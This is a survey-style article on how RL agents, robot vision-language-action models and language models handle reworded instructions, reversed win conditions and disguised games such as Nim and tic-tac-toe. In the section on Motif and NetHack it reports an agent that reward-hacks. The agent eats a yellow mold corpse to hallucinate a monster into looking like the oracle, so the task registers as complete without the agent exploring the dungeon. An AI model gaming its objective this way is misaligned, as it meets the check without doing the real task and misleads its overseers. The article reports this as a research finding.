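Neither experiment changed the text between training and testing. Ji He and colleagues had already tried this in 2015 with *Machine of Death*, a game in which the player chooses from up to nine commands at a time. Two people reworded all the commands except a few one-word ones, and 18.6% of the words in the new versions were missing from DRRN's vocabulary. The scene descriptions stayed the same. DRRN, trained on the original commands, earned an average reward of 11.2 with the original commands and 10.5 with the reworded ones. Random choices earned about −8, and experienced human players averaged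 16.0.

In one scene, people look up in terror and flee the street. DRRN's estimated value was 16.6 for "Look up" and −21.5 for "Ignore the alarm of others and continue moving forward". When the commands were reworded as "Turn up and look" and "Disregard the caution of others and keep pushing ahead", the estimates were 17.5 and −11.9. The second estimate rose by almost ten points, but the agent only has to rank the commands, and it still ranked looking up above moving on.

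This was a fairly mild test because DRRN represented a text by the words it contained, regardless of order, and the rewordings kept some of those words ("look", "others"). The agent could also still recognize every scene. Two simpler networks scored much lower than DRRN, but the rewording did not hurt them more. One went from 5.2 to 5.1 and the other from 3.4 to 3.6.

Zelinka (2018), in *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, could not consistently reproduce this result. The test was not an exact replication, because Zelinka used a different network, which reads words in order and earned about 15.4 on the original game. Among copies of this network with almost identical rewards on the original commands, some beat DRRN on the reworded ones and others did significantly worse. *Machine of Death* has three separate storylines, and when Zelinka tracked performance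 on the reworded game throughout training, the agent coped somewhat in only one of them.

Many policies earn the same reward on the training text, and training does not favour those that also handle unfamiliar words, so chance determines which kind a run produces. Chance matters more in a game with few decisions, where one bad choice can ruin the ending and even a random player finished with a positive reward in 8% of 10,000 games. One trained agent that still plays well on reworded text is therefore weak evidence for its training method.

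### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

One way to reduce the role of luck is to start from a language model that has already learned which words are alike, as EMMA did with BERT. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) used RoBERTa and Albert, two small language models from 2019, as *encoders*, the part of an agent that turns text into vectors. They either froze the language model or *fine-tuned* it, letting the game's rewards adjust it along with the rest of the agent. The games were Zork I and a set of household tasks, such as putting a dirty whisk in the dishwasher.

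Once the agents were trained, the researchers reworded the games with an automatic paraphraser or swapped words for synonyms and more general terms. The agent with frozen RoBERTa scored about as well as before. The fine-tuned one scored lower in Zork I, and the hash agent could not score in the reworded versions because every changed word gave it an unfamiliar code.

The reason they propose has to do with distances between vectors. Write E(z) for the encoder's vector for a text z, and suppose the rest of the network changes its estimate by at most L for each unit of distance between vectors. Then for a reworded text z′,

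|Q(E(z′)) − Q(E(z))| ≤ L · ‖E(z′) − E(z)‖

A language model trained on ordinary text tends to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, so the right-hand side is small for a good paraphrase. With hash codes, any change to the text makes it large. Fine-tuning adjusts the vectors to earn reward in one game, and if a synonym never occurs in that game, nothing keeps its vector close to that of the word it could replace.

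Gruppi and colleagues call this *semantic degeneration*. After fine-tuning on Zork I, RoBERTa's vector for "bloody axe" had moved towards "kitchen", because the two occur together in a situation that brings a reward. "Egg" and "nest" had moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. These few examples don't show how much of the lost score the drift explains. Fine-tuned agents also scored worse on the original games, so some of their apparent fragility may be poor learning. Their encoder kept changing during training, so the rest of the network received different vectors for the same description in different episodes.

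Freezing the language model doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with new wording either. When household games switched from familiar to unfamiliar vocabulary, the score of the agent with frozen Albert fell from 0.96 to 0.64 on easy games and from 0.41 to 0.16 on hard ones, though it barely changed at medium difficulty (0.66 to 0.65). The games with unfamiliar vocabulary also contain new objects, which makes them harder than games where only the description changes.

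In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a simulated 3D room to obey commands generated from a template, such as "Put a mug on the tray". The commands used only 19 different words, and the researchers kept the language model BERT frozen because they expected fine-tuning to overfit to such artificial language. They then tested the agent on synonyms ("Put a cup on the box") and on instructions that people had typed freely, which used 180 different words and included typing errors like "Keep the cup in atub".

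The table shows the success rates of several versions, in percent. "Typo noise" means that during training each character had a 1% chance of changing to one next to it on the keyboard.

| Encoder | Template commands | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Instructions typed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 98 | 10 | 42 |
| Trained from scratch, typo noise | 97 | 13 | 56 |
| Frozen BERT | 99 | 57 | 49 |
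| Frozen BERT, extra trained layer | 99 | 47 | 43 |
| Frozen BERT, extra trained layer, typo noise | 98 | 70 | 70 |

All five versions had mastered the template commands, so their training scores don't show the differences in the other columns. Frozen BERT made the largest difference for synonyms. For instructions typed by people, typo noise mattered at least as much, since an encoder trained from scratch with noise did better than frozen BERT without it. The extra layer made BERT worse only when there was no typo noise, and Hill and colleagues suspect that the layer had overfitted to the template commands it was trained on. In a small comparison, human players succeeded with 69% of the typed instructions. Some of these instructions were ambiguous or named the wrong object, so the best agent was probably close to the best achievable score.

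### Robots that ignore instructions and robots that depend on them

The best recent controlled tests come from robotics. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. These models start from networks trained on large amounts of text and images, then learn to act mostly by imitating demonstrations. Like the game agents, they learn to act from a narrow range of text, but they follow instructions rather than game rules, and the results below come from simulation.

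In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In one demonstration, they replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", and the robot still made nearly the same movements and reached for the salad dressing. This observation comes from individual runs, without a count of how often it happens.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the instructions lowered the success of ten models by 25 points on average, with drops ranging from 14 points for the sturdiest model to 50 for OpenVLA. Most other changes, such as moving the camera, lowered success more. But a model can also withstand rewording by ignoring the text, and OpenVLA-OFT resembles the tic-tac-toe agent that ignores its rule text. When the researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one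 group of tasks, and clearly worse only on long tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

Why would a model with a good grasp of language ignore it? Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a robot model based on the language model Qwen3-VL without any instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. In the training data, the scene nearly always gave the task away. If v is what the camera shows, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

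I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Given the scene, the left side is the mutual information between instruction and action, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction. If scenes with a cabinet always come with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, and imitation cannot teach the model to use the instruction.

In LIBERO Goal, a group of ten tasks, several tasks share the same scene, so the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. The model without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of runs, about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks, while the model with instructions succeeded in 97.4%. So these models can learn to use language when the training data require it. As a remedy, Lian and colleagues reward the model during training for actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. This raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on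 a separate set of four tasks.

An agent that can choose among ten practised tasks may still fail to follow a new instruction. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) gave π0.5 new tasks in familiar scenes, and its success rate fell from 93.8% to 21.4%. When the instruction named a new place to put the object, it failed in all 260 runs. Training on one of the new tasks raised success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, but training on 16 of them together, along with the original tasks, raised the average only from 26.2% to 27.5%.

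Some of the same models also have the opposite fault of being too sensitive to wording. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, October 2026) reports that π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui also searched for pairs of phrasings that differ by one edit. On tasks from the model's fine-tuning data, success rates differed significantly, by at least 18 points, in 44% of the pairs, compared with 5% on other tasks. Convoluted phrasing cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuning tasks and made no measurable difference on the others. Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only on tasks where training has taught it to, and that on those tasks it has learned particular phrases.

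Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction and leave the robot model unchanged. They first score many phrasings of some practice tasks in simulation. Claude, a large language model, then condenses the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". When a new instruction arrives, a language model rewrites it once according to these rules before the robot moves.

On 12 tasks not used to make the rules, rewriting improved π0's success by 16 to 27% relative to no rewriting, or about four to six percentage points from a starting rate of 23 to 26%. For π0.5, success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on fine-tuned tasks and did not change on other tasks. The largest gain, 45 points, came from changing "hot plate" and similar terms to "stove", but only about 9 of the 200 test phrases contained them. Some wording effects also vary by task, so no fixed rule can account for them.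 Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

Rewriting could help a game-playing agent in the same way if the agent was trained on one style of manual and receives another. It does nothing for an agent that ignores the text. Unusual rules would also need care, because a rewriter that tends toward familiar phrases might change "three in a row loses" to "three in a row wins".

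### A prompt that changed the reward

The wording of a prompt can also affect an agent that never sees it, by shaping the reward the agent learns from. *Motif* (2023) trains agents to play NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon full of monsters. The language model Llama 2 first judges which game messages are signs of good play, following a prompt that describes what to prefer. A reward function is trained on these preferences, and a separate agent then learns to play by trial and error, using this reward combined with the game's own.

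One task was to find a character called the oracle, who lives deeper in the dungeon. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the default prompt, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stood peacefully near another monster until that monster looked like the oracle, and the game counted the task as complete. An agent trained on the game's reward alone did not discover this trick.

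The researchers then gave Llama 2 a reworded prompt with very similar meaning and trained a new agent, which went down the dungeon to look for the oracle. On another task, where the aim was a high score, rewording the prompt made no significant difference. A plausible reason is that the oracle task can be completed in two very different ways, so a small change in the reward can change which one the agent learns. Two prompts are too few to show how often rewording would have this effect.

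## Do models follow a stated win condition that contradicts the usual one?

When a prompt states that three in a row loses, a language model has to follow that one sentence over the usual rule, which probably appeared many times in its training text. Researchers have used similar conflicts for some years to test whether models reason or recall. The 2023 paper *Reasoning or Reciting?* tested language models on counterfactual versions of familiar tasks, in which a usual assumption no longer holds. In the most direct test of win conditions, from April 2026, models judge finished games instead of playing them.

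### One board, two rules

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Its benchmark, VLM-Fix, has 300 finished boards for each of four games. In tic-tac-toe and a small version of Connect Four, a line of pieces normally wins. In Reversi the player with more pieces normally wins, and in Dots and Boxes the player with more boxes. Under the inverse rules, the line loses, or the player with fewer pieces or boxes wins. Each prompt states either the usual rule or the inverse one without naming the game, and asks who won or who lost. No board is a draw, and each player is the usual winner on half of the boards, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

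A model can fail such a question because it misreads the rule or because it overlooks something in the picture. VLM-Fix separates these causes by showing the same boards under both rules. A model that only has trouble with the picture should do equally badly under both, so a difference in accuracy has to come from the rule.

A little algebra helps with reading the results. Suppose a model sees correctly which player has the line with probability p, and always applies the usual rule when the prompt states it. Its accuracy under the usual rule is then p. If it applies a stated inverse rule with probability r,

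inverse accuracy = r·p + (1 − r)·(1 − p)

The last term covers cases where a model gets the line wrong and also ignores the reversal, and so names the right player. At r = 1 the two accuracies are equal, at r = 0 the inverse accuracy is 1 − p, and at r = ½ it is 50% whatever the value of p.

On average, the models answered 67.1% of questions correctly under the usual rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones, which is hardly better than guessing. The formula gives an r of about 0.57 for these averages, but this is a rough figure because the models differ a great deal. The last column of the table shows the expected accuracy of models that always apply the usual rule (r = 0). All figures in the table are percentages.

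| Game | Usual rule | Inverse rule | Inverse rule, if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 65.7 | 55.5 | 34.3 |
| Reversi | 71.9 | 51.8 | 28.1 |
| Connect Four | 57.3 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
| Dots and Boxes | 73.8 | 50.0 | 26.2 |

The accuracy gap between the usual and inverse rules is widest in Dots and Boxes, at 23.8 points, and narrowest in Connect Four, at 4.4. The Connect Four gap may be narrow because models that could barely identify the lines had little accuracy to lose. But when models reasoned step by step, they got 83.3% right under the usual rule and 79.2% under the inverse one, so they seem to follow this reversal better than those in the other games.

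A gap could also arise if a model named whichever player stands out on the board. To guard against this, Alam asked the ten open-weight models for the loser as often as for the winner, so a model with this habit would get half the answers right under either rule. The four commercial models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were asked only for the winner, so their gaps are harder to interpret.

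Thirteen of the 14 models did worse under the inverse rules. Molmo2-8B, a small open model, had the widest gap, falling from 71.5% to 42.1%. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 66.8% under the usual rules and 71.7% under the inverse ones. Most of that increase came from Connect Four, where its score rose from 53.0% to 86.7%. In Reversi it dropped from 85.7% to 67.0%, like the others. Its scores under the usual rules in Connect Four and tic-tac-toe (50.0%) are close to chance, so its higher score under the inverse rules probably has more to do with how it handled the pictures than with a better grasp of unusual rules.

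The gap remained when Alam replaced the pictures with typed grids of letters. Average accuracy was 69.2% under the usual rules and 58.6% under the inverse ones. GPT-4.1 named the right winner on 88.3% of typed Connect Four boards under the usual rule but on only 40.0% under the inverse rule, so it could find the line but often drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5.2 had much less trouble with typed boards, scoring 94.8% under the usual rules and 90.4% under the inverse ones across the four games.

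### When models reason before answering

In the results so far, the models had to name a player immediately. When Alam let them reason step by step first, accuracy rose to 85.0% under the usual rules and 74.1% under the inverse ones. On average, reasoning only partly corrected the weakness under inverse rules, but the results were split between models. The table gives each model's mean over the four games, in percent, with the usual rule first.

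| Model | Immediate answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 / 76.4 | 99.8 / 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.8 / 71.7 | 99.2 / 98.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.4 / 57.6 | 98.1 / 98.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 61.7 / 40.1 | 86.5 / 67.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 71.5 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.1 / 41.8 | 72.3 / 32.2 |

GPT-5.2, both Claude models and Qwen3-VL-32B had almost no gap left. Five small open models (Molmo2-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the last three in the table) account for about nine tenths of the remaining gap.

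Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by nine points under the usual rules but lowered it by almost ten, to 32.2%, under the inverse ones. A model that ignored the reversal entirely would have scored 27.7%, which is not much lower. Qwen had become better at working out who had the line or the most pieces, but it then applied the wrong rule, so this improvement lowered its score under the inverse rules. Molmo2-4B did the same in Dots and Boxes, scoring 83.9% under the usual rule and 13.0% under the inverse one.

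The newest models in VLM-Fix date from late 2025, and the best of them answered almost perfectly after reasoning, so the benchmark gives no reason to expect the stronger models of late 2026 to fail these questions if they can reason first. Reasoning may not always be enough, though. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3, fell back on the familiar solution when given altered versions of well-known mathematics problems and puzzles. In one case, a model was told explicitly that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi and dismissed the statement as a typo. Solving those puzzles takes many more steps than reading a finished board, which gives a model more chances to slip into a familiar routine.

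### What the word "winner" does

Alam attributes the gap to *semantic fixation*, which means keeping the default interpretation even when the prompt gives another. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who tend to keep using a familiar method when another would work better. If this explanation is right, the gap arises because models associate "winner" with "more pieces", and removing that association should help.

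Alam tested this by rewording the prompts. The ordinary prompt for inverse Reversi states that the player with fewer pieces wins and the other loses, and the model has to name the winner. A second version calls the two outcomes KAP and POM, so the player with fewer pieces is KAP, the other is POM, and the model has to name the KAP. A third version adds only that KAP is a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one. The board, the correct answer and the reasoning needed are the same in all three. The table shows average accuracy over all 14 models, in percent, again with the usual rule first.

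| Wording | Immediate answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 67.1 / 52.5 | 85.0 / 74.1 |
| Empty tags | 65.4 / 63.1 | 84.8 / 84.1 |
| Tags defined as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2 / 53.5 | 85.5 / 77.3 |

With empty tags, the gap for immediate answers shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3, almost entirely because accuracy under the inverse rules rose. The models can evidently apply a rule such as "fewer pieces means KAP" when the label has no usual meaning that conflicts with it. Defining the tags widened the gap again to 12.7 points, although a model doesn't need the definition to answer the question. The wording affected GPT-4.1 most. On inverse tic-tac-toe, it scored 76.0% with "winner", 85.3% with empty tags and 21.3% with defined tags.

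Changing the pictures had much less effect. Replacing the players' symbols with random letters, or giving the board a chequered background, left a gap of about 13 points. The order of the prompt did matter. When the ten open models had to answer immediately, the gap was 13.2 points with the picture first and 21.4 points with the rule first.

Alam also asked purely descriptive questions, such as which player has fewer pieces. Average accuracy was 71.0% on the questions that correspond to the usual rules and 68.8% on those that correspond to the inverse rules. Similar averages are expected for the open models, because they had to name both players in turn, and without a winner or loser the two conditions amount to the same pair of questions. In Reversi, Molmo2-8B answered 89.6% of the descriptive questions correctly and 82.2% of the questions about winners and losers under the usual rule, but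 only 41.4% under the inverse rule. It could usually tell who had fewer pieces but often failed to treat that player as the winner when the prompt required it.

Semantic fixation explains the open models' results well, but it doesn't fit GPT-5.2. When answering immediately, GPT-5.2 averaged 88.0% under standard rules and 76.4% under inverse rules with the ordinary prompts, and 88.1% and 78.4% with empty tags. Removing the association with "winner" barely narrowed the gap, so something else must account for most of it. GPT-5.2 only had to name winners, so the right answer under an inverse rule was always the player without the line or with the smaller count. It may find this player harder to identify when it has to answer immediately.

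The tags are a limited remedy for game-playing agents because an agent needs to know which outcome to pursue, and telling the models in VLM-Fix which outcome was good brought back most of the gap. Alam did not try a neutral instruction such as "play so that you end up as KAP", which might work better.

Familiar words also lead models to make errors outside games. Alam gave the same 14 models an existing set of pictures altered to contradict expectations, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. The models counted the legs correctly 3.6% of the time. When Alam turned the pictures upside down and had the models report legs as "items", accuracy rose to 22.2%. That is still poor, and the task involves no rule, but the increase suggests that unfamiliar wording can weaken an expectation from the training data.

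### Training on one rule or on both

Alam trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to see what happens when the win condition never varies in training. Alam trained one version of each on 8,192 questions about all four games under the usual rules, and another on the same number under the inverse rules. The training used both *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for each correct answer.

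Both methods improved accuracy on new boards under the rule used in training but lowered it under the opposite rule. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced the larger gain and also the larger drop.

The harm went in both directions. Models trained only on inverse rules got worse at the usual ones, even though the usual rules must have appeared far more often in their original training data. A few thousand examples were enough to establish a new default. Training on an unusual win condition therefore doesn't make a model follow the stated rules more reliably if that condition is always the same.

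A third version was trained on tic-tac-toe and Reversi under both rules and was then given the test on Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, which were not part of this training. It did better than the untrained model under both the usual and the inverse rules. In training, the correct answer for the same board depended on the rule text, and some of what the model learned carried over to other games. But the new games are similar to the old ones. Connect Four, like tic-tac-toe, is about making lines, Dots and Boxes, like Reversi, is about counts, and each inverse rule simply reverses the usual one. It is an open question how such a model would handle a different kind of win condition, such as "the player who moved last wins".

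### Playing for the inverse result in Nim

Judging a finished board takes one inference, but an agent playing the game has to keep applying the unusual goal over many moves. The available evidence on this comes mainly from Nim, in which players take turns removing objects. Whoever takes the last object wins under the *normal* rule and loses under the *misère* rule.

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with 31 items in one pile, from which each player takes one, two or three at a time. Under the normal rule, a player wins by leaving a multiple of four. Whenever the opponent then takes k items, the player takes 4 − k, and so eventually takes the last item. The right first move from 31 is therefore to take three. Under the misère rule, the player should leave one more than a multiple of four (29, 25 and so on down to 1),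 so the right first move is to take two. An agent that overlooks the word "avoid" in the misère prompt will take three, so the mistake is visible on its first turn.

Oh and colleagues recorded which agent won each game, but not whether it opened correctly. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, used six prompting methods, and played Nim and a variant called Fibonacci Nim against GPT-4o. In 24 comparisons between the normal and misère rules, the win rate was higher under the misère rule in 21, equal in one and lower in two. For example, when two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated each move, they won 28% of normal Nim games and 62% of misère games. One would expect lower win rates under the misère rule if the models tended to misread it.

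These results do not show that the models play better under unusual rules. Their opponent, GPT-4o, also had to follow the misère rule, and may have done so less well than they did. It chose the best move in about 95% of test positions in normal Nim, but Oh and colleagues did not measure its moves under the misère rule. If GPT-4o played misère games as though taking the last item won, it would have lost many of them, even to opponents that had read the rules poorly.

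The two exceptions both came from methods in which the model first writes down the win condition and a general strategy. With one method, GPT-4o-mini won 98% of normal games and 74% of misère games. With the other, Gemini 1.5 Flash won 80% of normal games and 54% of misère games. Perhaps the models reproduced the well-known strategy of leaving multiples of four, which wins normal games but has to shift by one for the misère rule.

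*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models at misère Nim against a program that never makes a mistake, which removes the ambiguity. The game starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, and on each turn a player may take any number from one pile. The second player can always win, and each model moved second in 50 games.

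With several piles, the best strategy is nearly the same under both rules. A player writes the pile sizes in binary and combines them with the operation XOR, which gives 1 in each column with an odd number of ones and 0 in the others. The player then tries to make a move that leaves a result of zero. The right move differs only near the end, when a player can leave nothing but piles of one stone. With piles of 5, 1 and 1, the right move under the normal rule is to take all five stones, because the opponent then takes one of the two left and the player takes the last. Under the misère rule, the right move is to take four, which leaves three single stones and forces the opponent to take the last one.

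An agent that ignored the misère rule would therefore play almost the whole game correctly and still lose every time to a perfect opponent, so the win rate is better evidence in this game than the share of correct moves. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 won all 50 of their winnable games, as did three smaller models. GPT-5 mini won 49, GPT-OSS 120B won 47 and GPT-5 nano won 44. All nine models can evidently play to win when taking the last stone loses.

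Nim can't show how models cope with a goal that contradicts a strong expectation, because they may already be familiar with the misère rule. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) uses the same four piles, tells players to avoid taking the last match, and calls the game "Nim". A model that has often seen Nim in this form has no contrary expectation to overcome. Rada and Lisý did not run the normal version for comparison.

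### Reversed chess and Connect Four

Chess, Connect Four and tic-tac-toe would make a harder test because their usual win conditions are well known. Studies of language models playing these games with the win condition reversed are hard to find. Results from the ordinary games show that such a study would need careful controls.

In reversed chess, where the goal is to lose, a player gives pieces away and soon reaches positions that rarely occur in ordinary games. Models can struggle with unfamiliar positions even under the usual rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all gave illegal moves in at least 70% of the positions least like those in their training data. A model could therefore play reversed chess badly just because the positions are unfamiliar, so a fair comparison would use equally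 unusual positions under both win conditions.

Connect Four has a different problem, because we couldn't tell whether a model that lost under the inverse rule had misread it or planned badly. Rada and Lisý found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won none of their ten games against a Monte Carlo tree search program under the usual rule. Tic-tac-toe looks more promising because the same three models chose a best move between 95.7% and 100% of the time in its ordinary form. If they often completed a losing line under the inverse rule, weak planning would be an unlikely explanation.

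## Do language models play the same game equally well under other names, stories and wordings?

Several experiments from 2026 tested language models on description shifts, such as new names or a new story. Most models played tic-tac-toe and Nim about as well when the games were disguised as when they were in their ordinary form. In a small poker game, however, rewriting the prompt in a different tone changed the ranking of six models. These results seem to disagree, but the experiments differed in what they changed (names, story or tone) and in what they measured.

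### Tic-tac-toe in four disguises

In August 2026, Rada and Lisý, whose misère Nim results appear above, also tested four disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. The mildest leaves out the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W. The number game is the magic-square version described earlier, in which three numbers must add up to 15. The shifted number game adds five to every number, so the winning total is 30. The river story recasts the original number game as two players each trying to cross a river of width 15 in three jumps. They take turns claiming jump lengths from 1 to 9, and a player wins by holding three lengths that add up to exactly 15.

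Nine models played 100 games of each version against a program that never makes a mistake, moving first in half of them. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if a perfect player could have chosen it, and excluded positions where every legal move was equally good. They also recorded how often the summary of a model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe. The table gives the percentage of optimal moves and, in brackets, the percentage of summaries that named the game. The first three models form the study's "efficient" tier, the next three its "intermediate" tier and the last three its "frontier" tier.

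| Model | Ordinary | B and W | Number game | Shifted numbers | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 (83) | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 (100) | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 (94) | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 (36) | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
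| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 (100) | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 (49) | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 (42) | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |

Changing the letters made almost no difference, and the nine models averaged 94.9% in both versions. Their average rose to 97.2% in the number game, although most people would find that version harder. Rada and Lisý suggest that the magic square is familiar to the models as a famous puzzle. Adding three numbers may also be easier for a language model than finding lines in a typed grid.

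Only some models show the larger drops, which are in the last two columns. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS 120B lost 10 to 12 points with the shifted numbers, while Flash Lite and Qwen lost 25 and 23 points in the river story. The story itself, not harder arithmetic, must have caused the river losses, because it uses the same numbers and total as the number game, which Flash Lite and Qwen played almost perfectly. They may have thought that only a player's first three jumps count, when any three of the claimed lengths may add up to 15. This is a guess, because Rada and Lisý did not analyse which moves went wrong.

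Flash Lite's play is the best evidence that the models weren't only recalling tic-tac-toe positions. If they were, they should play worse when they don't recognize the game. With the shifted numbers, Flash Lite made about two mistakes in some 220 scored moves, although only 26% of about 400 summaries named tic-tac-toe. Even if both mistakes came on moves where the summary didn't name the game, it got at least 98% of those moves right.

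How often a model names the game is a poor measure of whether it recognizes it, though. GPT-5 mini named tic-tac-toe in 36% of its summaries for the version that uses B and W on the ordinary board, and in 86% for the river story. The ordinary board is very unlikely to have been harder to recognize, so the model probably had no reason to mention the name. Recognition may also matter more in the river story than in other versions, since the two models that named the game least often in that story also played it worst.

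Even when their moves stayed just as good, the models produced more tokens (words or parts of words) per move. GPT-5.4 produced 807 in the ordinary game and 3,588 in the river story, and GLM-5.2 went from 3,772 to 13,868. The study set reasoning effort to "high" wherever a model offered the choice. Even in the ordinary game, GPT-5 nano chose optimal moves 88.0% of the time at high effort and 73.1% at low effort. With less room to reason, the models might have played worse under the disguises than they did in the study.

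### Light bulbs and a rescue that loses

Rada and Lisý disguised misère Nim in three ways. In one version, the piles become light bulbs that the players dim, and whoever switches off the last light loses. In another, players add stones until the piles reach fixed sizes, and whoever completes the last pile loses. The third is a story about four characters fleeing danger, and whoever helps the last one escape loses.

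The frontier models chose optimal moves at least 99% of the time in every version. The other models had the most trouble with the version where players add stones. GPT-OSS 120B's rate of optimal moves fell from 98.0% to 91.7%, Flash Lite's from 100% to 95.4% and GPT-5 mini's from 99.3% to 96.1%. To use the known strategy in this version, a player must first subtract each pile from its target size, which gives a model one more chance to make a mistake.

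The escape story is a better test of how models read a win condition, because helping the last character to safety sounds like a win but loses under the misère rule. Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 made no mistakes in it. A player that ignored the misère rule would have made mistakes near the end, so these four must have followed the stated condition. Already knowing misère Nim may still have helped them. Flash Lite, for example, named Nim in 94.5% of its summaries for this story.

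### New names for formal rules

Rewriting a game in English can accidentally add hints or ambiguities. Rules in the Game Description Language (GDL) avoid this because their logic doesn't depend on the names. In February 2026, Świechowski and colleagues used GDL to test the same four models on the same 35 games as before. They gave each model the rules and five moves, and asked for the resulting position. Then they replaced every name except GDL's keywords and repeated the test. For instance, "cell" became the placeholder "term12", the invented compound of dictionary words "openvessel" or the random string "AoinIj6".

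The table shows how often the models got the whole position right, in percent.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose loss with random strings was not statistically significant, but GPT-OSS 120B lost about four fifths of its correct answers or more. A more lenient measure gives a similar picture. The *Jaccard index* compares the set of facts in the model's answer, Y′, with the correct set, Y:

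J = |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y ∪ Y′|

The score is 1 for a perfect answer and falls with every missing or extra fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.87 with the original names and between 0.82 and 0.90 with the new ones. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 0.69 to between 0.24 and 0.35.

Replacing the original names with dictionary words hurt performance most, perhaps because the words' everyday meanings interfere with their roles in the rules. Reversi, also called Othello, is an extreme case. In two versions of it, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65% and 75% of positions right with the original names, 70% and 65% with random strings, and 0% and 5% with dictionary words. Meaningful names also helped more in longer sequences. Replacing them with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8.9 points after one move and 18.1 points after ten.

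GPT-OSS 120B was tested in both studies and did much better on disguised tic-tac-toe than on renamed GDL descriptions. The B and W version of tic-tac-toe changes two letters and leaves out a name, but the rules remain in ordinary English. Renaming a GDL description removes every familiar word except the keywords, and the model must then apply dozens of rules five times in a row without an error. The prompt also told the model to give only the answer. Changing the names can therefore be a trivial change or a severe one, and the GDL test still leaves out the win condition.

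### Rules that models fill in for themselves

Familiar names can also mislead a model. In the trading game *farmers*, a player who buys or grows an item loses any goods of a different type. Świechowski and colleagues believe that whoever wrote the description forgot two rules that would have let the player keep them. When asked whether the description contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the missing rules. But when asked for the next position, the Gemini models let the player keep the goods, as if the rules were there. These answers were wrong, because the game is playable as written.

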